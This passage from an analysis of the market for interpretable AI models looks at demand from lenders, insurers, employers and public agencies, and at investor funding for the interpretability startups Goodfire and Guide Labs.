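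A company selling scores to US lenders can therefore expect buyers to ask for accurate reason codes, documents for the bank's validators and probably constraints on whether each input can raise or lower the score. Most of this demand comes from the legal duty to send notices, which the looser supervisory guidance of April 2026 did not change. No score vendor appears to advertise a higher price for a readable model, which suggests that lenders don't value readability for its own sake, since some would presumably pay more for it if they did.

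### Insurance

Insurers affect this market in two ways, because they buy models to set prices and also sell cover to firms that use AI.

Insurers that buy models have a strong reason to choose readable ones where a regulator has to see their prices. Many US states require car and home insurers to file their rates and the rules for calculating them. A regression suits this well, because an insurer can turn it into tables showing, for example, how much a driver's age multiplies the premium. An insurer may use a more complex model to search for useful inputs and still file tables. It has less reason to choose a readable model for fraud detection or marketing, where it files no rates.

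SAS's *Study* (2026) claims that the value insurers get from AI depends on trust and transparency. This is a vendor's interpretation of its own survey. Also, an insurer can tell customers what role an opaque model plays without being able to explain the model's results.

Insurers could quickly lead firms to expect a demand for readable models by making them a condition of cover. So far they seem more interested in what kind of technology a firm uses than in whether its model is readable. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover by adding standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. The exclusion wouldn't apply to a lender whose model combines a thousand decision trees, though few people could follow it. It could apply to a lender that scores applicants with a simple points table and uses a language model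 only to fill in the form. The effect on either lender would be small, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and property damage and rarely pay for a wrongful refusal of credit.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It would exclude claims from any use of AI. These policies are more relevant to a lender, but the exclusion also applies to firms that chose an interpretable model.

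Some insurers sell cover against AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018 and bases its price on tests of how often a model is wrong. An opaque model with a low error rate could therefore be cheaper to insure than an interpretable one with a higher rate. No insurer appears to have announced a discount for interpretable models.

### Hiring and public agencies

Employers have bought screening software on a huge scale without being able to interpret it, as the 1.1 billion rejections in the Workday case suggest. The rules they face have so far encouraged them to ask vendors for recent bias audits rather than interpretable models. Since 2023, New York City has required an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates between groups, which works equally well for an opaque model, so employers there have little reason to ask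 for the scoring rules.

That may change in 2027, when Colorado's new law takes effect and job applicants in California can ask how an automated system used their data. Employers will then need vendors to supply reasons for individual decisions, much as lenders do now. In California, though, employers may find it cheaper to have a recruiter make the decision than to replace the software.

Public agencies have gone further in their contracts. EU bodies and national authorities can use voluntary model clauses for buying AI, which an expert group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses for high-risk systems require the supplier to help explain individual results, including the key factors and the changes to the input that would have changed the outcome. Under such a contract, the Houston school district could have demanded that SAS explain the teachers' scores.

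These clauses are the clearest written expectation in any of these markets, but a supplier could meet them with counterfactual search and SHAP if the results were accurate.

### General business software

Buyers of general business software show the least interest in interpretable models. At the UK firms, the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. An assistant that summarises meetings doesn't make decisions about people, such as whether to refuse them a loan, and an employee can check its summary without knowing how the assistant works.

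Firms manage the risk mainly by limiting what the software may do. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had agents that support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need a person's approval for some actions, and only 2% had broadly autonomous agents. These limits can work even when nobody can interpret the model, but firms' other safeguards are incomplete. Although 94% had a firmwide policy or set of standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

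Consultants also present governance as the main obstacle. In a survey quoted by Grant Thornton, half of the respondents said governance and compliance barriers had contributed to AI projects failing or underperforming. Explainability was only one of the top-ranked risks in a global survey of financial services summarised by Burges Salmon, along with bias, data protection and hallucinations. A vendor selling a readable language model for office work would have to convince buyers that the model addresses the risk they care about most and is worth using despite being weaker.

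### What investors are paying for

Investors have been much more enthusiastic. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that studies how neural networks work internally, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Anthropic had invested in an earlier round, described in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI later considered buying the company for at least four times its February valuation.

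A valuation reflects what investors hope a company will earn. The venture capital firm Work-Bench attributes its investment in Goodfire to "community & long-term conviction" and mentions having known the chief executive for more than eight years. It expects the money to pay for research, product development and partnerships in AI agents and the life sciences, and does not list lending or insurance.

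Goodfire's named customers and partners also want to make discoveries or improve a model. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, and describes work with the healthcare startup Prima Mente that found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease inside a biological model. The company also used its methods to halve a language model's hallucinations. A partial view of a model's workings can help with these goals, but a lender explaining why it refused a loan needs an account that holds for that applicant.

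Rakuten, the Japanese internet group, comes closer to a regulated use. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* mentions Rakuten's work with Goodfire on detecting personal data in several languages. Rakuten owns a bank and a credit card business, but detecting personal data protects privacy and doesn't explain credit decisions. According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, the company also offers Silico, a product for understanding and debugging models, and customers have to request access to it.

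Guide Labs aims more directly than Goodfire at firms that must explain their decisions. Its pitch on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator names medicine, lending and drug discovery as fields where experts want to know why a model gave its answer. Guide Labs raised a $9 million seed round in 2024, and it has raised far less than Goodfire overall. In June 2026 it launched Clarity, an invitation-only platform. A bank paying to use Clarity for its refusal letters would be better evidence of demand than either company's funding, but neither company appears to have announced such a customer.
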